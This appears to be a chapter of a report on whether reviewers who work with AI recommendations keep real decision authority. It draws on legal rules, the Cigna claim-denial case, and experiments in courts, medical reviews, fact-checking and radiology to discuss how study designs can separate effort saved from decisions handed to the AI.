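A person can look at every case and still depend on the AI for the options. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of an AI model of the same name, gives figures on how often this happens. The developers used AI agents to help build the model, and the report covers 769 task records from 56 participants. For each decision, the records show separately who proposed the chosen option and who selected it.

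People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters. In 55.4% of all such decisions, a person selected the AI's proposal, which implies that people selected a human proposal in only about 30%. The AI both proposed and selected in another 9.2%. People kept more control over goals, where they made 93.4% of final choices and the AI supplied 16.9% of the proposals.

The report treats these figures as evidence that people retained most final decisions. People certainly retained the formal choice, but someone who compared four methods and someone who was offered one and told the agent to go ahead would both count as having selected a method. The participants were also describing their own work on their employer's or laboratory's product, and few people like to report that they only approved what a machine suggested.

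Other evidence in the report is mixed. People requested or made substantive revisions to 56.5% of the AI's main outputs, so they were not just approving whatever it produced. Most of the AI's proposals were variations on a direction that a researcher had already set. But the median number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks, and *Atria Dawn* concedes that each decision now rests on more agent work than one person can inspect closely. Many researchers also ran agents in modes that skip permission requests, so that long jobs would not stall. According to the report, nobody deliberately decided how much authority to give the agents, and its limits came from what was convenient.

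### When there is no time to disagree

Agreeing with an AI is usually quicker than overriding it, because an override may need a written reason or a supervisor's approval. A quota can then limit how many errors a reviewer corrects, even if she notices them all.

Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes a day. She needs 6 minutes to check a case and accept the AI's recommendation, or 20 minutes to check it and override. With 50 cases a day, she has time for 12 overrides. With 75 cases, she has time for two. If the AI is wrong in 8% of cases, six of those 75 recommendations are wrong, and she can override at most two of the six. The signed decisions would look as if she agreed with the other four.

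In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that a system called PXDX let doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her about 20 hours at the average speed.

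Two Cigna members then sued in a federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, they argued that Cigna relied on an algorithm instead of the thorough and fair review that state rules require. Cigna replied that the system is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI, and that it checks billing codes on common, low-cost procedures so that doctors get paid faster. Cigna also said that nobody is refused care, because the review happens after treatment.

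This reply is partly persuasive, because a mismatch between a diagnosis code and a procedure code may need no medical judgement, in which case a second of review might be enough. But the denials went out over a doctor's signature as findings about medical necessity, so patients could reasonably assume the doctor had considered their case. Whether the software counts as AI makes little difference here, since a fixed rule can settle a claim as completely as a language model can.

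The 1.2-second figure also doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. ProPublica later reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a congressional committee chair, cited a reversal rate of about 80% in a letter to Cigna about the system. That rate was for a different kind of decision, on requests for approval before treatment, and her letter only raised the possibility that PXDX denials were similar.

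In March 2025, the California court dismissed some of the members' claims and let others continue. One issue was whether Cigna could use the system when its health plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court decided only whether the allegations, if true, were enough for a case.

### When the law counts a person as involved

European law already distinguishes a real human decision from a signature in several ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In most of these cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome.

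Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators said that an organisation can't avoid the article by adding a token human step. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who rejects a claim without opening the file would have trouble meeting that standard, although it doesn't apply to an American insurer's domestic claims. The 180 applicants would have a simpler argument that their decisions were solely automated, because nobody at the municipality saw them.

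In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this would leave a gap in legal protection, because the bank can't explain the score and the agency would not have to.

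This is close to a test of who had effective authority, but the court didn't set a measure of how strong the dependence has to be. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score leads to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. Like any agreement fraction, this doesn't prove dependence by itself.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules concern whether a person can intervene, so a hiring manager who could call up any of the 180 rejected applications but never does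 might satisfy much of the wording.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The rules took effect in February 2026 and treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make significant decisions this way in more cases, provided they tell the people affected and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such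 as health records.

The Act doesn't specify how much human involvement is meaningful. It requires anyone assessing this to consider how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. It also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. They would have to settle cases like that of a reviewer who has full authority to override the AI but only has time to do so twice a day.

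## Which study designs can tell saved effort from transferred decisions?

Some studies of assisted review cannot separate saved effort from transferred decisions, however many cases they include. *Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification*, a conference abstract by Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues (2026), describes a test of Laser AI, a program that helps reviewers decide which medical articles to include in a review. The researchers work for Evidence Prime, which makes the program. Laser AI read about 500 articles on five drugs, answered screening questions about each one, highlighted the supporting passages and suggested a decision. An experienced reviewer saw all of this and accepted or rejected the suggestions. The researchers then used the reviewer's decisions as the reference standard (the answers counted as correct) and reported that the AI was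 about 98% accurate.

That figure is an agreement fraction, because the decisions counted as correct were the reviewer's own, made after seeing the AI's. A reviewer who accepted every suggestion unread would have given the AI 100%. Suppose the AI was wrong on 50 of the 500 articles and the reviewer caught ten of those errors. The study would report an accuracy of 490 ÷ 500, or 98%, although the AI was right on only 90% of articles and 40 errors remained. If the AI was wrong on just ten articles and the reviewer caught all ten, the result would also be 98%.

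For the same reason, the 98% isn't evidence that the reviewer controlled the outcome. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the workflow preserved expert control over final decisions, which is true of formal authority. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a record of accepted and rejected outputs looks the same whether the person reviewed them or rubber-stamped them. Nowak and colleagues also call the checking efficient, but they report no times and had no unaided arm for comparison. Laser AI may well be accurate, but earlier studies in the same programme are better evidence of that because they compared it with established reference standards.

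An independent standard has to come from people who are not responding to the AI's recommendations. For the court tool, Worledge and colleagues had three research assistants separately label each case using written guidelines, and took the majority answer. They decided against using the court's past decisions because staff had made those under time pressure.

Even this standard has limits. On the requirement about the last payment date, pairs of research assistants agreed in only 88% of cases, so a difference of a point or two in reviewers' accuracy would mean little. For two of the seven requirements, the research assistants found no file that failed, so the study couldn't show whether a reviewer would notice if the tool wrongly approved one.

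### Randomised arms and a blind audit

When an independent standard exists, the simplest useful design randomly assigns cases to unaided or assisted review. Researchers can then calculate Lijo's two numbers, time saved and excess escaped errors, from the active times and a blind audit of the final work. The unaided arm also provides the denominator of the verification effort ratio. The auditor should not see the AI's recommendations, because they could influence the audit as they influence the reviewer.

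This design needs many cases. Lijo calculates that METR's first developer study, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect only changes in time of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks. Errors are harder to study because they are rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in escaped errors from 5% to 8%, an auditor would have to check about 1,060 cases from each arm. Each case in the court study needed three research assistants, who took 14 minutes each. At that rate, the audit would take nearly 1,500 hours of work.

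The number of reviewers matters too, because one reviewer's cases tend to resemble each other. In Lijo's simulations with 16 workers, a method that treated every task as independent produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value only 88% of the time.

Once the auditor has established the right answers, researchers can measure the AI-alone baseline with almost no extra work by scoring the AI's recommendations on the same cases. They can also run the tool on the unaided cases without showing reviewers its output. Assisted reviewers who only match the baseline, like Group A in the earlier example, add no accuracy overall.

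Comparing groups with and without a tool and auditing the results still doesn't show who made the decisions. The law students who used the court tool were faster and more accurate on average than those who worked without it. They could have checked the tool's output quickly, or simply accepted it from a tool that was better than they were. Worledge and colleagues therefore analysed over-reliance separately.

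### What separate arms leave unknown

Comparing two arms doesn't even show how many decisions the tool changed. Suppose reviewers refuse 20% of applications unaided and 30% with the tool. Since each application goes through only one arm, nobody knows what would have happened to it in the other. These are the two extremes for 100 applications:

| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with or without the tool | 20 | 0 |
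| Refused only without the tool | 0 | 20 |
| Refused only with the tool | 10 | 30 |
| Approved with or without the tool | 70 | 50 |
| Decisions that depend on the tool | 10 | 50 |

Both columns give refusal rates of 20% and 30%, so the tool changed somewhere between 10% and 50% of individual decisions. In general, if p₀ is the refusal rate without the tool and p₁ the rate with it, then

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ share of decisions changed ≤ the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and 2 − p₀ − p₁

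If the refusal rate were 20% in both arms, the tool could have changed anywhere from 0% to 40% of the decisions. So an office that finds the same refusal rate before and after introducing a tool can't conclude that the tool had no influence.

Adding more cases of the same kind makes the two refusal rates more precise but does not narrow the possible range for the share of decisions the tool changed. Splitting the cases into groups can narrow it. Suppose a quarter of applications lack a required document. Reviewers refuse 80% of these without the tool and 90% with it, while for complete applications the rates are 0% and 10%. The overall rates are still 20% and 30%. The tool can have changed only 10% to 30% of decisions on the incomplete applications and exactly 10% on the complete ones, or 10% to 15% of decisions overall.

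### Asking for a decision before showing the AI's

If reviewers record an initial decision before seeing the recommendation, researchers can count the changes directly and calculate the switch fraction and the reliance rates. But by then the reviewers have already done the work the tool was supposed to save them.

Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to decide a case unaided and four when she sees the AI's recommendation from the start. If she has to decide before seeing it, she spends the ten minutes and then perhaps two more comparing her answer with the AI's. Timing only this human-first arm would suggest that the tool increases review time by 20%, when in ordinary use it reduces it by 60%. To measure both changed decisions and the time saved in ordinary use, a study needs at least an unaided arm, an AI-first arm and a human-first arm.

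Combining results from these arms requires care, because asking for an initial decision may change how people respond to advice. A reviewer who has already decided may defend her answer, while one who sees the AI's answer first may never form her own. Researchers can check for this by comparing final decisions. If reviewers accept more wrong recommendations in the AI-first arm than in the human-first arm, the switch fraction understates the AI's influence in ordinary use. Reviewers may also put less effort into an initial decision when they know the AI's answer comes next, which would make their initial decisions less accurate than those in the unaided arm.

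People also change their minds without help. To allow for this, researchers can ask some reviewers to reconsider their initial decisions without seeing the AI's recommendation. If 3% of decisions change in this group and 12% change among reviewers who see the recommendation, the AI accounts for about nine percentage points.

Human-first review of a random tenth of cases would raise the average time in the example only from 4 minutes to 4.8. But a tenth of 1,000 cases gives 100 initial decisions. If reviewers disagree with the AI in a fifth of those, the switch fraction would be based on only 20 cases.

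### Varying the advice

Researchers can also keep the AI-first workflow and vary the advice. Suppose reviewers in an experiment on closed cases see no recommendation on some files and a randomly chosen "refuse" or "approve" on the rest. They refuse 40% of files without advice, 70% with a "refuse" recommendation and 25% with an "approve" recommendation. Compared with no advice, a recommendation to refuse raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points and a recommendation to approve lowers it by 15, so the difference between the two is 45 points.

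If no reviewer goes against the AI's recommendation just because the AI made it, then reviewers would refuse 25% of files and approve 30% whatever the AI said, and its recommendation would decide the outcome for the other 45%. That share is close to a direct measure of the AI's effective authority, because the advice was unrelated to the files' contents. Some of the 45% may be borderline files on which either answer is defensible. With 200 files under each kind of advice, the 95% interval for that share would be about 36% to 54%.

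An office cannot tell from its ordinary records how much the AI's recommendations change reviewers' decisions. Reviewers who never read the recommendations might still refuse 70% of the files where the AI recommends refusal and 25% of the others, because the AI tends to recommend refusing weak files and reviewers tend to refuse them anyway.

Random advice is often wrong, so reviewers may soon notice and stop trusting it. Many tools also give reasons, so somebody would have to write a plausible explanation for each wrong answer. A more realistic design assigns cases at random to one of two real systems, or two settings of the same system, and looks at the cases where their recommendations differ. The court could do this with the looser and stricter readings of the hearsay rules. This would show how much the tool's settings determine clerks' decisions on a question of judgement, which an audit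 against a fixed standard could not show.

Another version varies how much of the output reviewers see. One group of clerks could get only the links to the relevant pages, and another the links plus the word "Satisfied". If the links alone save nearly as much time, most of the saving comes from easier searching, and the court could keep that saving without showing a recommendation. A 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues summarise, provides some evidence that this can happen. AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

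### A randomised trial in a bail court

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report a trial that randomised advice in a working court. They believe it is the first such trial of a risk score with real judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with other considerations, such as the county's resources, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

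Court staff calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge was free to ignore it. Among the 1,891 first arrests the researchers analysed, judges gave signature bonds in 705 cases without the score and in 705 with it. From these totals alone, the score would appear to have had no influence.

But because staff had calculated a recommendation even when the judge didn't see it, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could compare judges' agreement with it in both groups. The counts in the paper's 2024 preprint give these rates of cash bail:

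| What the score recommended | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Judges set cash bail more often when they saw a recommendation for it and less often when they saw a recommendation against it, and the two shifts almost cancelled out. Seeing the score raised judges' rate of agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0), from 69.9% to 75.5%.

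These counts also show that ordinary records can overstate a score's influence. When judges saw the score, they set cash bail 40 percentage points more often if it recommended cash bail than if it recommended a signature bond. But the gap was 28 points when they hadn't seen it, so showing the score accounts for only about 12. The overall bail rates imply only that the score changed at least 0.4% of decisions. Splitting the cases by recommendation raises that minimum to about 5% but leaves the maximum at about half.

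Researchers have a harder time establishing whether the score improved the decisions, because of what statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so researchers cannot count the cases in which bail was unnecessary.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use random assignment to solve part of this problem. The share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary bail. So if a larger share of one group got a signature bond and behaved well, a correspondingly smaller share of that group must have got unnecessary bail.

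In the 2020 version of the data, 494 of the 943 people whose judge didn't see the score (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime. When the judge saw the score, 503 of 948 (53.1%) did. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, wrong decisions fell by less than two points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a trial of this size. Using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

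The trial had no arm in which the score alone determined the decision, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits for the AI-alone baseline. From these limits, they could still conclude that following the score in every case would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because more people would have had to post unnecessary bail. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have made the decisions worse. The more the judges had deferred to the score, the more of its mistakes they would probably have made.

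The results come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. Several features of the design also limit what they show:

- The printout included the person's criminal history as well as the recommendation, so some of its influence may have come from the facts and not the advice.
- Judges who saw the score in half their cases could have learned how it worked and applied the same reasoning to the rest, which would make its effect look smaller. The researchers analysed only first arrests partly for this reason.
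- The framework calls a decision right or wrong according to what the person would do on a signature bond, whether or not cash bail would have prevented it. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, criticise risk scores for the same omission and propose scores that also consider what the intervention would change.

The trial suggests that the judges kept most of their effective authority, but the analyses don't cover how long they spent on each case, so we can't tell whether the score saved them any effort. The trial was also slow, with about 30 months of random assignment and two years of follow-up planned.

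### Seeded errors

Natural errors can be too rare to study, as with the two court requirements that every file met. Researchers can instead place known errors among the cases. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. Catching 40 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 15% and 26%. Even a group that catches all 50 could still be missing up to about 6% of such errors.

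Researchers need a comparison before they can take a catch rate of 20% as evidence that reviewers have stopped checking. Other reviewers should decide the same 50 files unaided. If they get 45 right, the wrong recommendations probably led the assisted reviewers to accept mistakes they would not have made themselves. If the unaided reviewers get only 12 right, the files are hard, and the low catch rate is little evidence of the AI's influence.

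Results for individual reviewers are much less reliable. Someone who catches two of ten errors also has a catch rate of 20%, but the confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Staff rankings based on so few errors would mostly reflect chance.

The result depends heavily on which errors are seeded. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, one kind of seeded error replaced a company's figure with another company's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. The reviewer caught 89% of these when it could look up at least one line, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Lijo warns that detection rates for seeded errors can overstate how many natural errors a reviewer would find. He planned to check this but couldn't, because the AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own. The most realistic errors to seed are probably mistakes that the tool being studied has already made on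 real cases, along with the explanations it gave for them.

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. A test in which a fifth of the recommendations are wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors caught by reviewers who normally see one error in a hundred cases. But a test at that realistic rate needs 5,000 cases to include fifty seeded errors.

Reviewers who know they are taking a test may also check more carefully than usual. Time records can help detect this. If reviewers spend five minutes per case during the test and three in an ordinary week, the catch rate doesn't describe their ordinary work. It is better to tell staff that tests will happen from time to time, without saying when. This also avoids most of the deception, and any extra care it produces becomes part of their routine.

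Airport security is the best-known precedent. Software at many checkpoints inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. The screener then gets a message that the item was not real. Screeners know about the tests but can't predict them, and because they look at so many bags, the results build up quickly. One weakness is that screeners may come to recognise the images if the collection is small.

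If a reviewer misses an error seeded in a live court file, the court could enter a judgment against someone who doesn't owe the money. Baggage screening tests don't carry a similar risk, because a screener who misses a picture of a gun hasn't let a real one through. Anyone who seeds errors in live cases therefore needs a reliable way to withdraw them before the decision takes effect, and someone has to decide those cases again without the false recommendation. If the office can't guarantee this, it should use copies of closed cases, although reviewers may recognise them from their dates and take less care because nothing depends on the outcome.

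Withholding the AI's advice from an unaided arm also raises an ethical question, and is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows whether the tool helps. If good evidence already shows that the tool prevents harmful mistakes, researchers should use closed cases for the unaided arm as well.

### Matching results to explanations

Each design leaves something out, so the best evidence comes from combining them. The table assumes that researchers measured active time in randomised arms. "Transfer" means that effective authority moved to the AI, whether or not the decisions improved as a result.

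| Result | Interpretation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time falls, and assisted reviewers catch nearly all the seeded errors that unaided reviewers would have avoided | Saved effort | Reviewers still decide against the AI when it is wrong |
| Time falls, randomly assigned advice moves outcomes strongly, and reviewers accept errors they would have avoided unaided | Transfer | The recommendation settles cases that reviewers could have decided correctly |
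| Time doesn't fall, but randomly assigned advice moves outcomes strongly | Transfer | Reviewers work as long as before but follow the AI |
| Links to the evidence save time, and adding a recommendation saves more but lets more seeded errors through | Both | Searching became easier, and some checking stopped |
| Time falls, and the catch rate stays high for some kinds of case but drops for others | Both | Reviewers check some cases efficiently and leave others to the AI |
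| Time falls and accuracy rises | Undecided | Reviewers may be checking well or accepting the answers of a better AI |
| Time falls and the overall refusal rate stays the same | Undecided | Changes in opposite directions may cancel out |
| Time falls and reviewers agree with the AI in 98% of cases | Undecided | The AI may be accurate, or reviewers may not be checking |
| Time falls and reviewers miss most seeded errors, but nobody has tested unaided reviewers on the same files | Undecided | The files may be too hard for reviewers with or without the AI |

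## What have studies of assisted reviewers found?

Most studies of assisted reviewers use only one or two of these designs, so they usually answer only part of the question. The study of the Los Angeles court tool comes closest to a full answer. It measured time, used an independent standard, and compared assisted reviewers with both unaided reviewers and the tool alone.

### Law students checking court files

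Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool's recommendations and citations. Each student reviewed 12 files and decided whether each of the seven requirements was satisfied. They had up to ten minutes per file, and any requirement they hadn't reached by then counted as satisfied.

With the tool, students took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement, which implies a drop from about 49 seconds to about 37. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6.0% of the unaided rate. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

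| Requirement | Unaided accuracy | AI-alone accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
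| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88.4% for unaided students, 92.7% for the AI alone and 93.7% for assisted students. A court that accepted every recommendation without checking it would have got about four fifths of the improvement that assisted students showed over unaided ones. The assisted students beat the AI on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and the study did not establish that these differences were more than chance.

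Most of the gain came from students rejecting fewer valid files. For checks of the last payment date, the published rates imply that unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 files and missed three defects in 204 reviews. Assisted students wrongly rejected about 23 and missed one. The court tends to make the opposite mistake of accepting defective files. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, it rejected none on these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The students' gain in accuracy may therefore not carry over to court staff, who have few wrong rejections to avoid.

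The tool also helped students find some defects. When the company asked for more than its complaint had claimed, students noticed in 11 of 18 reviews without the tool and in 17 with it. But when a defect should have prevented a judgment altogether, students rejected 8 of 11 cases without the tool and 9 of 11 with it.

To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at the cases where the tool was wrong. Judging by its accuracy, about 100 of the 1,428 recommendations that students saw were wrong. Assisted students caught most of these errors, but unaided students generally did slightly better on the same cases, by a few cases per requirement. In those few cases, the tool probably led students to accept a mistake they would otherwise have avoided, although the assisted and unaided groups were different students.

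The students also overruled the tool when it was right. They made about 90 mistakes in total. Since they caught most of the tool's errors, at least 30 or so of these mistakes must have come from rejecting a correct recommendation, which they would not have done if they were accepting whatever the tool suggested.

The results suggest that AI assistance saved students effort and shifted a small share of the decisions to the AI. Students saved the most time on the four requirements that involve searching many pages, which fits the idea that citations replaced much of the searching. But Worledge and colleagues don't report how often students opened the citations, and no group received the citations without the recommendations. We can't tell, then, how much of the time saving came from each.

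The students also had more time than court staff do. At 37 seconds per requirement, an assisted student needed about 4.3 minutes for the seven requirements, and an unaided one about 5.8. Court attorneys have about four minutes per file on average. Worledge and colleagues expect a tighter limit to make unaided reviewers miss more defects, which would increase the tool's advantage in accuracy. A tighter limit could also shrink the time saving, because both groups might use all the time they had. It might also lead assisted reviewers to stop opening the citations, which could turn the small transfer into a large one. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, which could also show whether staff check less as they get used to the tool.

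### Extracting data from medical papers

Data extraction means copying facts from a published study, such as the number of patients or the main result, into a structured form. Two experiments found time savings similar to the court's, but neither measured how reviewers responded when the AI was wrong.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, tested LEADS, a language model they had trained on published medical reviews. Two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half of them with access to LEADS's answers. With those answers, the average time per task fell 26.9%, from 113.9 seconds to 83.3, and accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

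The study has no AI-alone baseline for these tasks. In a separate sample that people checked by hand, LEADS was right on 66.2% of items about a study's characteristics and 56.7% of those about its results. If it was about as accurate here, the two researchers must have corrected many of its answers to reach 85%. They said that the answers needed checking but helped them find the right place in the paper, while without LEADS they spent much of their time reading the whole paper. This suggests that LEADS saved effort, but there were only two participants, and they recorded their own times. The article is also inconsistent about whether the tasks were assigned at random.

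The same article includes an experiment on choosing studies for a medical review, in which the time saved looks more like work transferred to LEADS. Fifteen clinicians picked up to ten relevant studies from lists of 30, with or without LEADS's ranking and reasons. With LEADS, they found 81% of the studies that the published review had included, compared with 78% without it. Their average time fell from 580 seconds to 449, a drop of 22.6%, although the article gives 20.8%.

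Participants said the scores let them quickly exclude the studies LEADS rated lowest and safely include those it rated highest, so the score seems to have replaced some of the reading in clear cases. Wang and colleagues also report that people excluded nearly all the studies that LEADS excluded, and treat this as evidence that LEADS is reliable. But the agreement could partly reflect people following the score.

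The other extraction experiment is a randomised crossover trial, in which each person works both with and without the tool. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) recruited four physicians and a pharmacist at a Japanese centre for infectious diseases. Each read four papers on mpox and filled in a form with a summary, an assessment and a proposed clinical action. For nine of the 20 tasks, they also had a summary by OpenAI's o3 model.

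The tasks took 27.5 minutes on average with the AI summary and 34.5 without it, a difference of 7.0 minutes, or 20%. The headline result of 7.9 minutes, or about 23%, comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and papers, which matters because the two conditions had different mixes of both. The article's discussion wrongly presents 7.9 minutes as the difference between the two averages. The 7.9-minute result was not statistically significant (95% interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster).

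Accuracy was 100% in both conditions. The first author judged whether each answer conveyed the paper's meaning, without knowing which condition it came from. With nine correct answers out of nine, the true error rate could still be as high as about 28%. Because every answer was correct, the accuracy scores also can't show whether decisions shifted from the reviewers to the AI.

The perfect score is harder to interpret because the AI received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. The papers averaged 3,365 words, so it probably saw about half of a typical one. Either the reviewers read the rest themselves, or the marking didn't depend on it. Ishikane and colleagues did not report how many errors the summaries contained, so the trial can't show whether the AI saved the reviewers effort or made decisions for them.

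### Fact-checkers who took longer with help

AI help doesn't always save time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked online workers whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate. The researchers built a fact-checking assistant from Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups of about 70 workers saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

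The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them. Every form of help increased the time people spent per task on these sentences. The increase was largest for people who saw only the search results, perhaps because they had the most to read. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, showing people a single percentage from the AI slightly reduced their effort.

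| Help shown | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures.) Reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The search results and quotations alone were the only form of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

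People in this study let the AI decide more often, even though they spent longer on their decisions. An office that watched only for falling review times would have missed this change. The researchers offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its wrong verdicts. In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where errors were easier to see, a higher bonus did reduce over-reliance.

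Jain and colleagues also showed people two opposing arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. People didn't over-rely on these arguments, but they didn't benefit from them either, and may have ignored so much text.

The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with no help, the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Search results and quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better AI, reasoning and verdicts would give higher overall accuracy than search results and quotations once the AI was right about 74% of the time. People would still follow the AI's mistakes, but it would make fewer of them.

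The benefit also depended on the workers, since those who could already do the task had less to gain from the AI and could still be misled. In a later round with more practised workers, unaided accuracy on the least certain sentences was 74.1%. Search results and quotations no longer improved it significantly, and the full output, including the AI's confidence, reduced it to 70.0%.

In the study's most accurate arrangement, the AI decided alone when its confidence was above a threshold, which covered about 85% of the 1,918 sentences, and people decided the rest by majority vote. This arrangement was right on 89.3% of all sentences when the people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had the search results and quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so these results may be slightly optimistic. With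 the practised workers, the quotations barely improved its accuracy.

### What happens when researchers make the AI wrong

Three experiments in medical imaging gave people advice that was often wrong. The best known, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 46% for the most experienced.

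These effects are very large, but they don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and included no unaided readings. Part of the drop could be due to right suggestions helping radiologists, and the mammograms in the two groups also differed. The experiment is strong evidence that the suggestions influenced radiologists, including experienced ones, but it does not show whether the suggestions saved time.

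In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) timed nine radiologists as they checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel that can rupture. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI marks and once without. On half of the scans, the AI had marked something that wasn't an aneurysm. The radiologists didn't know this, and the researchers had first shown them five correct examples to build trust.

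Average reading time fell from 179.4 seconds to 136.0, or 24%. The share of aneurysms found rose from 0.88 to 0.97, and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared stayed at 0.79. Judged by these averages, the tool saved time and helped find more aneurysms at no cost. The results by experience are less reassuring:

| Without AI → with AI | Under a year in neuroradiology | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
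|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 228 → 164 seconds | 157 → 126 seconds | 154 → 118 seconds |
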